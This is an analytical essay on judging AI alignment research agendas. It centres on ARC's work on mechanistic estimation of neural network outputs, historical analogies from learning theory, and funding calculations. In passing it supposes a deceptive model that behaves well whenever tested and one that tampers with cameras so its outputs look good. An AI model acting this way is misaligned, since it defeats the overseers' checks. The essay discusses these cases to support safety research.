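Twin primes are an example of how a relevant fact can correct a rough estimate. A number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, there would be about 6,247 pairs of twin primes below a million, and infinitely many in total. But if $n$ is an odd prime, $n+2$ is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Accounting for this, and for similar facts about division by 3, 5 and larger primes, raises the estimate to 8,248, much closer to the true count of 8,169. This doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture. Christiano and colleagues wanted a general algorithm that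 uses relevant facts to revise its estimates in this way.

ARC's researchers also believe that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that a better argument could include. For several years, though, they had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. In 2025 they introduced one, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every type of network should have an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

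Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a question about the network and $x$ is a random input. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. So an estimator $G$ with an explanation $\pi$, running for about as long as those samples would take, has to satisfy

$$E_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, E_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr].$$

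If there were only one question, $\pi$ could contain the answer. ARC therefore averages over many questions and limits $\pi$ to roughly the length of $\theta$. The principle requires only that a good explanation exist. A more practical version also requires a second algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes. At worst this would roughly double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

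### What "mechanistic" means

The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has no formal definition for. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0, and 100 test runs all give an output of 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator puts it at $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because the tests cover only 100 of about a million inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator has to be given that explanation.

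*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives an example in which this caution helps. The task is to find out whether numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose 1,000 numbers are checked, and 520 have an even number of prime factors while 480 have an odd number. Sampling then gives a difference of 4 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator that presumes independence divides the surplus of 40 by $2^{30}$ and gets practically zero, which is much closer to the truth. It can use randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

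In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) conjecture that some mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Requiring the method to be mechanistic makes sense for a model that might be deceptive, since such a model could behave well on every input anyone tries. But nobody can prove or refute the conjecture without a definition of "mechanistic". The paper's theorem is much narrower, and it doesn't depend on that definition because it compares only accuracy and computing time.

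### The theorem about random networks

The theorem concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), among the simplest neural networks. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed activation function $\phi$ to each entry of the result, and repeats:

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi\bigl(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi\bigl(W^{(1)}x\bigr)\cdots\bigr)$$

The network has $L$ hidden layers with $n$ neurons each. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a common choice for a network before training. The entries of the input are independent standard normal variables. The algorithm receives one set of weights and must estimate the network's average output over all inputs.

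The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. For a fixed number of layers, each run takes about $n^2$ steps. A mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so the total time is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ is a polynomial, an algorithm that doesn't run the network at all can achieve an error of the same order in time

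$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

which saves a factor equal to the width. The condition is that $\varepsilon^2$ must be at most of order $1/n^2$, though it can't shrink faster than every power of $1/n$. The saving therefore begins at accuracies for which sampling would need around $n^2$ runs, or 65,536 at width 256. For larger tolerances, they prove only that a simpler version matches sampling up to a constant factor. The guarantee is also average-case, since the error is an average over random weights, and it is asymptotic in the width.

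### Passing a distribution through the layers

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, a method from the 2022 paper. It passes cumulants through the network instead of inputs. Cumulants are summary statistics that describe how the neurons' values are distributed. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it.

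With one hidden layer, the calculation can be exact. One example is a network that uses ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The value entering a neuron is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ equal to the length of the neuron's weight vector. The neuron's average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. Multiplying these averages by the last weight matrix gives the network's average output.

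Deeper networks are harder because the outputs of the first layer are neither normal nor independent. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, write the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit the normal distribution, and use the series to estimate the new cumulants. Keep cumulants up to order $K$ and drop the smaller terms.
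4. After the last layer, output the means.

Width helps because a sum of many weakly related terms has a nearly normal distribution. The algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$ by tracking cumulants up to order $K$.

Cutting off the series in step 3 is not enough to achieve this. The formula for a covariance involves powers of the previous covariance. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/16 at width 256, so its higher powers are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately and track one extra number when $K$ is odd. When they removed both corrections in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width.

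The remaining difficulty is the size of the description, which at width 256 includes $256^3$, or nearly 17 million, third-order cumulants. For $K\ge3$, a factorised form reduces the computation to about $n^K$ steps, while sampling takes about $n^{K+2}$ steps to reach an error of $1/n^K$. At exactly these accuracies, the factorised form takes fewer steps by a factor of $n^2$. A slightly stricter tolerance requires the next order of cumulants and reduces this advantage to $n$, the factor in the theorem.

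### Experiments, rare events and distillation

The experiments used ReLU networks and compared each estimate with an average over 17 billion samples. At width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often performs worse than sampling when measured by running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

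The test closest to ARC's aim replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, an event with a probability of 1.8 in a million has a 1% chance of appearing. The algorithm estimated such probabilities with a relative error of under 30%, and it outperformed every other method tested for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million. However, these events were ordinary extremes of a random network, and a trained model's rare failures might have much less regular causes.

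Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train an MLP of width 8, by gradient descent, to imitate a random one of width 16 (distillation). This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the smaller network moves away from its random starting point.

### Deeper networks and a public contest

For random networks, the main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, so a deep network also needs to be wide to keep this bound small. In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a public contest to find better methods. ARC wrote in the announcement that its methods "break down as the depth grows", but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

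AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, where the networks had 32 layers of width 256, tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. The table combines these results with those of the original experiments.

| Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Result |
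|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | Cumulants better by about 1,000 times |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulants better, mostly by 10 to 100 times |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Fourth-order cumulants start to lose |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Sampling better |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulants better by about 200 times |

The figure of 200 comes from *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a contestant who ranked about tenth at the time. It uses the contest's score, which combines error and computation, rather than the measure in the earlier rows, but the pattern fits the conjecture quite well. The contest's second phase has the same ratio of depth to width as the original four-layer experiment. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 1/128. Its architecture is different, but this ratio suggests that depth may be a smaller obstacle for large models than the first phase implies.

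In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) concluded in the first phase that a sampling-free method could not yet beat running the network. Pepper's estimator had about four times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo for the same amount of arithmetic. Supplying the true means and covariances at every layer would have made it 4.7 times better than sampling, so the difficulty was tracking them through 32 layers. Calculating the third-order cumulants exactly would have used at least 1.4 times the entire compute budget.

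*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that another team's better approximation of fourth-order cumulants cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but was still about eight times worse than a good quasi-Monte Carlo rule. The survey also describes a proof that, in the limit of infinite width, such a rule is within 0.024% of the best possible for the same number of fixed sample points with non-negative weights. Much more accurate methods will therefore probably have to use information about the particular network. ARC is counting on this, but an adaptive sampling method could use such information too.

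In the comments on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a reader asked whether automated search could find better algorithms, and whether they would be useful without a theoretical basis. ARC replied that it expected to learn from them but that this remained to be seen. In the contest, 504aldo, whose code the AI model Claude wrote, then found that a single number per layer is enough to approximate much of the fourth-order information from the covariances. This halved the contest score (lower is better), but why it works is an open question. An unexplained shortcut may no longer work after the network is trained.

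### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem leaves out most of what ARC would need for a real model:

- *Trained networks.* Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops them.
- *Adversarially chosen networks.* Someone could pick weights for which the usual approximations fail.
- *Great depth.* The number of layers has to stay fixed as the width grows.
- *Narrow networks.* Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.
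- *Real data.* The inputs follow a known normal distribution, while people's requests to a chatbot have no such formula.

ARC compares the theorem to part of the base case in a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, although ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

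By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. The low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest in these networks, so the explanation supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC had worked out how to supply them, but not how to sum the resulting infinite series efficiently in every case.

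Earlier evidence from trained models was less encouraging. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still. According to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models such as random MLPs.

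### The rest of the plan

Winer, who writes in a personal capacity, describes how the theorem would fit into a full method for aligning a powerful AI. Developers would monitor training, record structure as it appears in the weights, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. This requires several ingredients:

- *Estimators that work from the weights.* The 2026 theorem is one of ARC's best results here. ARC also has methods for other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.
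- *Tools for finding structure and using it to improve the estimates.* Winer says that ARC has many "half-baked thoughts" about this.
- *A way to handle real data.* Winer would allow ordinary sampling to learn what inputs people send, because nature, unlike the model, hasn't been under pressure to look good. ARC has spent little time on the details.
- *A precise definition of good behaviour.* Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.
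- *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which is optional. It would recognise when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because the model has tampered with the cameras. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

The plan relies on watching training because a finished network could be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights hid its workings this well, no efficient analysis of them would reveal more than running the model. Recording each piece of structure as training adds it might avoid this problem, but no theorem yet shows that it does.

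*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's research, says it is unclear exactly why a solution would be so valuable. ARC's answer is strongest for rare failures, where sampling clearly doesn't work. It is weaker for deception, because the estimate depends on the quality of both the definition of catastrophe and the explanation behind it. A more serious concern is that the general principle is hard to test, because ARC can always attribute a failed estimate to an incomplete explanation. The principle makes testable predictions only for specific problems, such as the ones in the contest.

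Some problems involve finding structure and using it in an estimate, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Winer says good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag" for the agenda, but doesn't say how long the failure would have to continue. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, provides possible test cases. By ARC's standard, explaining one of these models means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs its task.

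## Which early signs separated programs that advanced from programs that stalled

The older programs give some idea of how long an agenda like ARC's might take to produce its next major result. In the table, the wait runs from a program's first weak result to its "next major result", the first later one that removed much of the weakness or put the theorem to important use. Choosing that later result takes some judgement. For example, counting decision lists instead of the VC dimension would shorten the wait in PAC learning from five years to three.

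| Case | Weakness at the start | Years to the next major result | What improved | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging of opinions (1962) | Holds only in the limit, under an assumption nobody can check | 31 (learning in repeated games) | Uses in game theory, weaker forms of merging | A general rate of convergence |
| PAC learning (1984) | Covers a few classes of formulas | 5 (VC dimension) | Richer classes, nearly exact sample sizes | Efficient learning of general DNF formulas |
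| Boosting (1988) | Barely beats guessing | 2 (weak learning equals strong learning) | Speed, amount of data needed | Accuracy when labels are wrong |
| Circuit lower bounds (1981) | Restricted circuits only | 4 (exponential bound for parity, first bound for clique) | Bounds for shallow and monotone circuits | Strong bounds for general circuits |
| Logical induction (2016) | Holds only in the limit | 7 (bounded agents) | Computing time per decision | Any general rate |
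| Debate (2018) | Debaters need unlimited computing power | 5 (honest debater needs only polynomial time) | Debaters' costs, resistance to obfuscation | Arguments in which every step matters |
| Learning with incomplete models (2024) | No efficient algorithm | 2 (efficient learner for robust bandits) | Running time, in one special case | Outcomes from a finite list |
| Estimating networks (2026) | Wide random networks only | None yet | Accuracy in a public contest | Nothing yet, but trained networks remain out of reach |

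Almost no row is purely a success or a failure. PAC learning results cover many classes of formulas but not general DNF. So it makes more sense to ask whether an early sign predicted progress towards a particular goal than whether it predicted the fate of a whole program.

The alignment programs are also too young to judge, so the four older cases are the better test. Debate is eight years old. Circuit complexity was that old in 1989, two years after Smolensky's results and five years before anyone could explain why its methods would stop working.

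### Signs in the theorem itself

The easiest sign to check is whether the guarantee rules anything out, because checking only requires putting numbers into it. PAC learning, which advanced, passes this check. Valiant's first bound was loose, but 64,000 examples are still a small part of the million possible inputs, so the theorem ruled out the need for a learner to see nearly all of them. The merging theorem fails the check because it excludes no finite record of disagreement. Kalai and Lehrer could still build on it because they only wanted to explain how players eventually reach an equilibrium. The check seems to indicate how soon a theorem will be useful in practice more than how much theory will grow out of it.

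A weakness confined to one assumption or number also looks hopeful, because researchers can work on it and leave the rest alone. In debate, researchers cut the honest debater's computing power from unlimited to polynomial while keeping the basic game. But this sign can mislead. Razborov's bound for clique had one seemingly isolated restriction, a ban on NOT gates, and comparing monotone and general circuits for perfect matching showed that the ban could account for much of the difficulty. An observer can list a theorem's assumptions when it appears, but may need a comparison like this one to find out which of them the result depends on.

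An amplification method is probably the most valuable sign, but it is hard to see in advance. In 1988, Kearns could not tell whether boosting was possible, even though Valiant's 1984 definition already included the condition that makes it work.

This sign fails for circuit complexity, which had an amplification method before it had a result strong enough to amplify. For a million inputs, Valiant's 1977 result on depth-three circuits needs a lower bound with an exponent roughly 230 times as large as the one in Håstad's bound. Boosting, by contrast, can start from almost any advantage over guessing. So it also helps to check how strong a result must be before the method applies to it.

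### Signs in what other people do with the theorem

One sign that a program's definitions are good is that outsiders use them to state and solve new problems, though this takes a few years to appear. The sign was accurate for PAC learning, where Rivest needed little more than Valiant's definition to introduce decision lists and prove that they are learnable. It was misleading for circuit complexity, where ten researchers proved new bounds between 1981 and 1987, but only for restricted circuits. AI has also made this sign less informative. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound is evidence that they stated the problem precisely, but not that other people find the agenda worth their time.

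A precise statement of the main obstacle helped research on debate. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, with examples that a new protocol would have to handle, and a protocol that handled them appeared in 2025. Circuit complexity is again a counterexample. Razborov and Rudich's barrier is the most exact account of an obstacle in any of the older cases, but it came after the rapid progress had ended, and 17 more years passed before Williams's proof. Stating an obstacle precisely helps researchers stop wasting effort, but it does not guarantee that anyone will overcome it.

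The last sign is that experiments can test the claim, as they could with boosting. AdaBoost measures its weak learner's accuracy in every round, and surprising experimental results on overfitting led Schapire and colleagues to a new theory. But the sign has so far been misleading for Johnston's proposal about mimics. It came with a fairly simple experiment, yet few people seem to have taken it up. Conversely, no experiment could have established the parity bound, because nobody can run every small circuit.

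### Why counting the signs fails

By 1987 circuit complexity showed four of the six signs. Its theorems ruled out a great deal, each seemed to have one removable restriction, Valiant's amplification result was ten years old, and outsiders were solving new problems. Boosting in 1988 showed three: a guarantee that ruled something out, a weakness in a single number, and a precisely stated open question. A funder who chose the program with more signs would have picked circuit complexity just before it slowed down and boosting succeeded.

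These two programs are better distinguished by whether their first results depended on the restriction that later work had to remove. The parity bound depended entirely on its restriction, because general circuits compute parity easily. Weak and strong learners' guarantees both cover every distribution, so boosting did not have to give up the property that made it work. An observer could have made both comparisons at the time.

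Whether a proof depends on a restriction was a poor guide to progress in debate. The 2018 theorem depended completely on debaters with unlimited computing power, yet researchers later removed that assumption by finding new protocols with new proofs. Dependence on a restriction is a reason to doubt that a particular proof will extend, but a much weaker reason to doubt that another proof exists.

### Matching lower bounds: completion or ceiling

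Some programs stop because they have finished. A matching lower bound shows that no method of a given kind can do much better than the best one known. Researchers can take this to mean that the question is answered and they can move on, or that the approach will never be good enough.

Whether a lower bound settles a problem or exposes a limit of the approach depends on what the program needs. In the three-level debates with 99 subclaims per step and a sensitivity of 4, the known protocol uses 191 human answers and the lower bound is 58. If the program can collect a few hundred answers, that part of the problem is essentially solved. If all 99 subclaims have to be true at every step, the same theorem gives a minimum of about 873,000 answers, which is too many for most purposes. Håstad's bound for parity likewise settled the question for people interested in parity itself, but it was a limit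 for anyone who hoped to use parity to get the stronger bound that Valiant's 1977 result requires.

A lower bound limits only the methods it covers. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. If the items are whole numbers between one and a million, a program can instead count how often each number occurs and write them out in order. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, put this method, counting sort, at about $4n$ steps, or four million here. It can beat the lower bound because it never compares two items. The equivalent for debate would be a protocol that doesn't treat human judgement as a black box.

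### The perceptron and a wrong negative verdict

The signs can also make a program look less promising than it is. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learns to recognise patterns. It computes a fixed set of features of an image, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. When it wrongly rejects an example, it adds that example's features to the weights, and when it wrongly accepts one, it subtracts them.

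By 1962 several researchers had proved that if any setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, this rule finds one after finitely many mistakes. The proof is short. Treat the threshold as one more weight, let $x$ be the list of an example's features and let $y$ be its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The rule starts with $w=0$ and replaces $w$ by $w+yx$ after each mistake. Suppose no $x$ is longer than $R$, and some weight vector $u$ of length 1 satisfies $y(u\cdot x)\ge\gamma$ for every example, where $\gamma>0$. Each mistake then raises $u\cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$ and raises $|w|^2$ by at most $R^2$. After $k$ mistakes,

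$$k\gamma \le u\cdot w \le |w| \le R\sqrt{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

If $\gamma$ is a tenth of $R$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it processes. But $\gamma$ can be tiny, as it is when the task is to decide which of two 20-bit numbers is larger and the features are the bits. The best possible $\gamma$ then gives a bound of about $1.2\times10^{14}$ mistakes. This is over a hundred times the number of possible inputs, so memorising every answer would give a better guarantee.

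In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert called it "vacuous" to cite the convergence theorem as assurance that a machine will learn, because a machine with finitely many settings would also succeed by trying them all. Its speed compared with this exhaustive search is what matters, and they found tasks for which learning time grows more than exponentially with the size of the image. They also proved limits on what a perceptron can compute, whatever its weights. For example, no perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected if each feature depends on only a small part of the image.

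The smallest example of such a limit is exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone has to push the total over the threshold, so both together push it even higher, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes. One extra "hidden" unit solves this by switching on only when both inputs are on and then subtracting 2 from the total. Researchers knew hidden units help but had no good way to train them. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up on the problem around 1966, as its money ran out, and turned to robotics. Bernard Widrow, who worked on similar networks, moved to adaptive filters, where a learning rule for single-layer networks later became standard in modems.

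Minsky and Papert only briefly discussed networks with several trained layers. They stated their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" without proving it, and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave the answer 17 years later in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986). They replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the output. Their method works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts the weights accordingly. In one test, the first two symbols of a sequence determined the next four. After training on 20 sequences, the network completed four of five new ones correctly, and all five when the researchers repeated the test from different starting weights.

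Backpropagation has no counterpart to the perceptron convergence theorem, because it can get stuck at settings that are better than nearby ones but still poor. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely happened in practice, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism was "misplaced". Current AI is based on networks trained with backpropagation.

The six signs would mostly have supported the pessimists. The convergence theorem's guarantee was vacuous for hard tasks, and there was no amplification method. Experiments were possible, but Minsky and Papert describe the results of perhaps a hundred groups as generally disappointing, with machines that did well on simple problems and deteriorated quickly on harder ones. The breakthrough was a method with a weaker guarantee that worked much better, and nobody could have predicted it by studying the theorem.

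O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's 1969 judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems too harsh, since capable groups had already tried and failed to train hidden layers, and Minsky and Papert labelled their view an intuition. It was a reasonable forecast for the next ten years but a poor reason to abandon the subject, because failed attempts don't prove that success is impossible. Money also affected the outcome. Papert later told the story, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants a defence agency's research funds for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsman sent to kill her rival.

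Hindsight makes the perceptron's problem look easier than it was. Knowing the solution, we can describe the abrupt threshold as a single assumption that researchers could have relaxed separately, which is one of the six signs. But researchers in the 1960s described the difficulty as the lack of a training procedure, which didn't identify the threshold as the obstacle. The same bias probably affects the other cases here, because an observer in 1984 or 1988 didn't know which features of a theorem would matter.

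### How often first results improve

The eight cases are a biased sample. The older ones are in the table because they became famous, and the alignment ones because people are still working on them. A sign that every famous success shares may be just as common among forgotten failures. Suppose half of all programs succeed, every success shows a certain sign, and 80% of failures show it too. Seeing the sign then raises the chance of success from 50% to only 56%.

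Sherry and Thompson provide a less biased comparison for algorithms. They chose 11 areas of computer science from the syllabuses of 20 leading universities. For each area, they took one textbook from each decade since the 1960s where one existed, for a total of 57. They used these textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem exactly, and searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case running time by more than a constant factor as problems grow.

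The families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm, but around half improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial-time method replaced an exponential-time one. For inputs of a million items, 30% of the families improved faster than computer hardware did.

Progress also came in rare jumps. In 1977, the first algorithm for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum took about $n^3$ steps. By 1982, the best algorithm took about $n$ steps, which is the minimum because any method must read the whole list. More typically, a problem whose best algorithm took $n^3$ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of getting one that took $n^2$, or about one in seven over a decade. Ten years without improvement are therefore weak evidence that no faster algorithm is possible.

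Seven of the eight cases in the table have a major follow-up. If each case had an even chance of a follow-up, seven or more would have one just 3.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because Sherry and Thompson measured running times, while the table covers many kinds of theorems, but it suggests that fame and current interest strongly influenced the choice of cases.

Their figure of one half is biased in two ways. Textbook authors leave out many problems that led nowhere, which makes the figure too high. But some of the families that never improved may have started with an optimal algorithm, and counting those as failures makes it too low. For a first theorem that is not yet in a textbook, an even chance of substantial improvement is probably somewhat optimistic.

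### How well experts predict success

If no list of signs works well, a funder might ask experts instead. Wen, Si and colleagues tested how well this works for experimental research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair.

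The experts' majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly below chance. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact raised this to 60%. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs reached 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, chance could account for much of the difference. The experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, so they were probably not very good at the task.

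Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but the majority opinion was no better than guessing. They were also often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work, which is a particular worry for anyone judging theory. However, the study covered only experimental work, and an expert who can follow a proof may have more evidence to judge by.

Being close to a project doesn't necessarily help in forecasting its results. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed early-stage experiments based on seven published papers and forecast the results. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only how often such events occurred for the other papers. But an outside model that read only the original paper and the agents' registered plans forecast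 about equally well.

Forecasts of whole research topics are rarer still. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) found only one line of earlier work that scored such forecasts against an external standard. The standard required at least one correct forecast of a growing topic for every three errors, counting both false alarms and misses. In a 2020 study of about 100,000 groups of papers, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack met it in six of nine domains. Their forecasts covered three years, which would be far too short for the merging theorem.

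### Whitt's and Haufe's criteria

Whitt's tests for a good analogy work fairly well for debate. Irving and colleagues borrowed from interactive proofs, a field that theorists understood well, and the mapping was precise enough to produce new protocols. But the perceptron, whose analogy was with the brain, would have failed the tests. Minsky and Papert traced its popularity to an image of the brain as a loosely organised network with random connections, at a time when scientists knew little about how brains compute. The analogy between restricted and general circuits would have passed, since theorists understood both sides and could state the difference exactly.

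Haufe's criterion, that a program unexpectedly produces several families of solvable problems, fits the older programs well. PAC learning led to boosting, and natural proofs turned out to yield learning algorithms. The criterion even fits the merging theorem, which proved useful in game theory and in the testing of experts. But nobody can observe unexpected results early, and some programs, such as circuit complexity, are fruitful in this sense without reaching their goals.

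Schindler and Duerr describe another part of Haufe's account that could be applied sooner. When scientists solve some problems in a class, they start to treat the whole class as solvable, as when Newton's treatment of elliptical orbits extended to every orbit shaped like a conic section. Smolensky's method handled circuits that count modulo any prime but fails for circuits that count modulo 6, which seemed to be the next case. An observer could have seen this in 1987 by checking which property of primes the proof used.

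## How to assess an alignment agenda from its first theorem

A reliable sign of mathematical progress would help a funder estimate how likely somebody is to strengthen a theorem. In AI alignment, a funder also needs to know how much the stronger theorem would help make real systems safe, because an agenda can make good mathematical progress without being very useful.

### Progress and usefulness

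Suppose agenda A has a 40% chance of reaching the theorem it aims for, but that theorem has only a 10% chance of making deployed systems noticeably safer. Agenda B has a 10% chance of reaching its theorem, which would then have a 60% chance of helping. The overall chances of success are

$$A:\; 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06.$$

Agenda A will probably look better for years, because its researchers will publish more improvements. B is still worth half as much again.

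It makes sense to estimate usefulness first, because that doesn't require predicting which theorems will be proved. An assessor can assume that the best theorem the agenda could produce has been proved, then list what a developer would still need before relying on it. For debate, the list includes judges without systematic errors and training that finds the honest strategy. For ARC's work on estimating networks, it includes a precise definition of catastrophe. The longer the list and the harder its items, the lower the estimate of usefulness should be.

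The estimated chance of a proof and the estimated usefulness have to refer to the same theorem. Researchers often make progress by adding a condition, as they did when they restricted debate to stable arguments. The condition makes a proof more likely but can exclude the cases that matter most, so anyone who raises the first estimate should also recalculate the second.

### Paying for a test first

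Most alignment agendas have too short a record to estimate either number confidently. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a brief map of the field, lists nine agendas with four to ten papers each. A funder can often pay for a small test before deciding whether to fund the whole program.

Suppose a program has a 10% chance of a payoff of 100 and costs 15. Its expected value is $10 - 15 = -5$, so it isn't worth funding outright. Now suppose that a test costs 1, and that 80% of good programs pass it but only 20% of bad ones do. The calculation goes as follows:

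1. A program is good and passes with probability $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. It is bad and passes with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. So 26% of programs pass.
2. Among those that pass, $0.08/0.26$, or about 31%, are good. Funding one of them has an expected value of about $31 - 15 = 16$.
3. The funder pays 1 for every test and 15 only after a pass, which gives $0.08 \times 100 - 0.26 \times 15 - 1 = 3.1$.

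The option to stop turns a loss of 5 into a gain of about 3, although the program hasn't changed. The gain depends heavily on how many bad programs pass, and it would fall to zero if 43% of them did.

A good way to test a theoretical program is to try a specific next step that would be hard if the approach were flawed. Proving the theorem for one slightly more realistic case is usually a better test than improving a constant, since researchers can often improve a constant even when the approach is flawed.

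### Deadlines

A safety theorem is worth much less if it arrives after developers have built the systems that needed it, so timing can reverse a ranking of agendas. If agenda A is sure to finish in time but agenda B has only a 50% chance of doing so, B's overall chance of success falls from 6% to 3%, below A's 4%.

Deadlines also count against testing first, because the test delays the program. Suppose the program in the example costs 3 a year for five years and the test takes one year. Testing first would delay the finish to year six. The funder could instead start both at once and stop the program if it fails the test. That costs $1 + 3 + 0.26 \times 12 = 7.1$ on average, so the bet is worth 0.9 instead of 3.1, but it saves a year. If a result in year five would certainly be in time, starting both at once is better whenever a result in year six has more than a 28% chance of being too late.

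Some theoretical work keeps part of its value even if time runs out before it is finished. If AI systems do much of the later research, they can take over a precisely stated problem more easily than a half-finished intuition. So a short deadline favours agendas that produce clear definitions and testable partial results early over those that are useful only once complete.

### Arguments over the value of proofs

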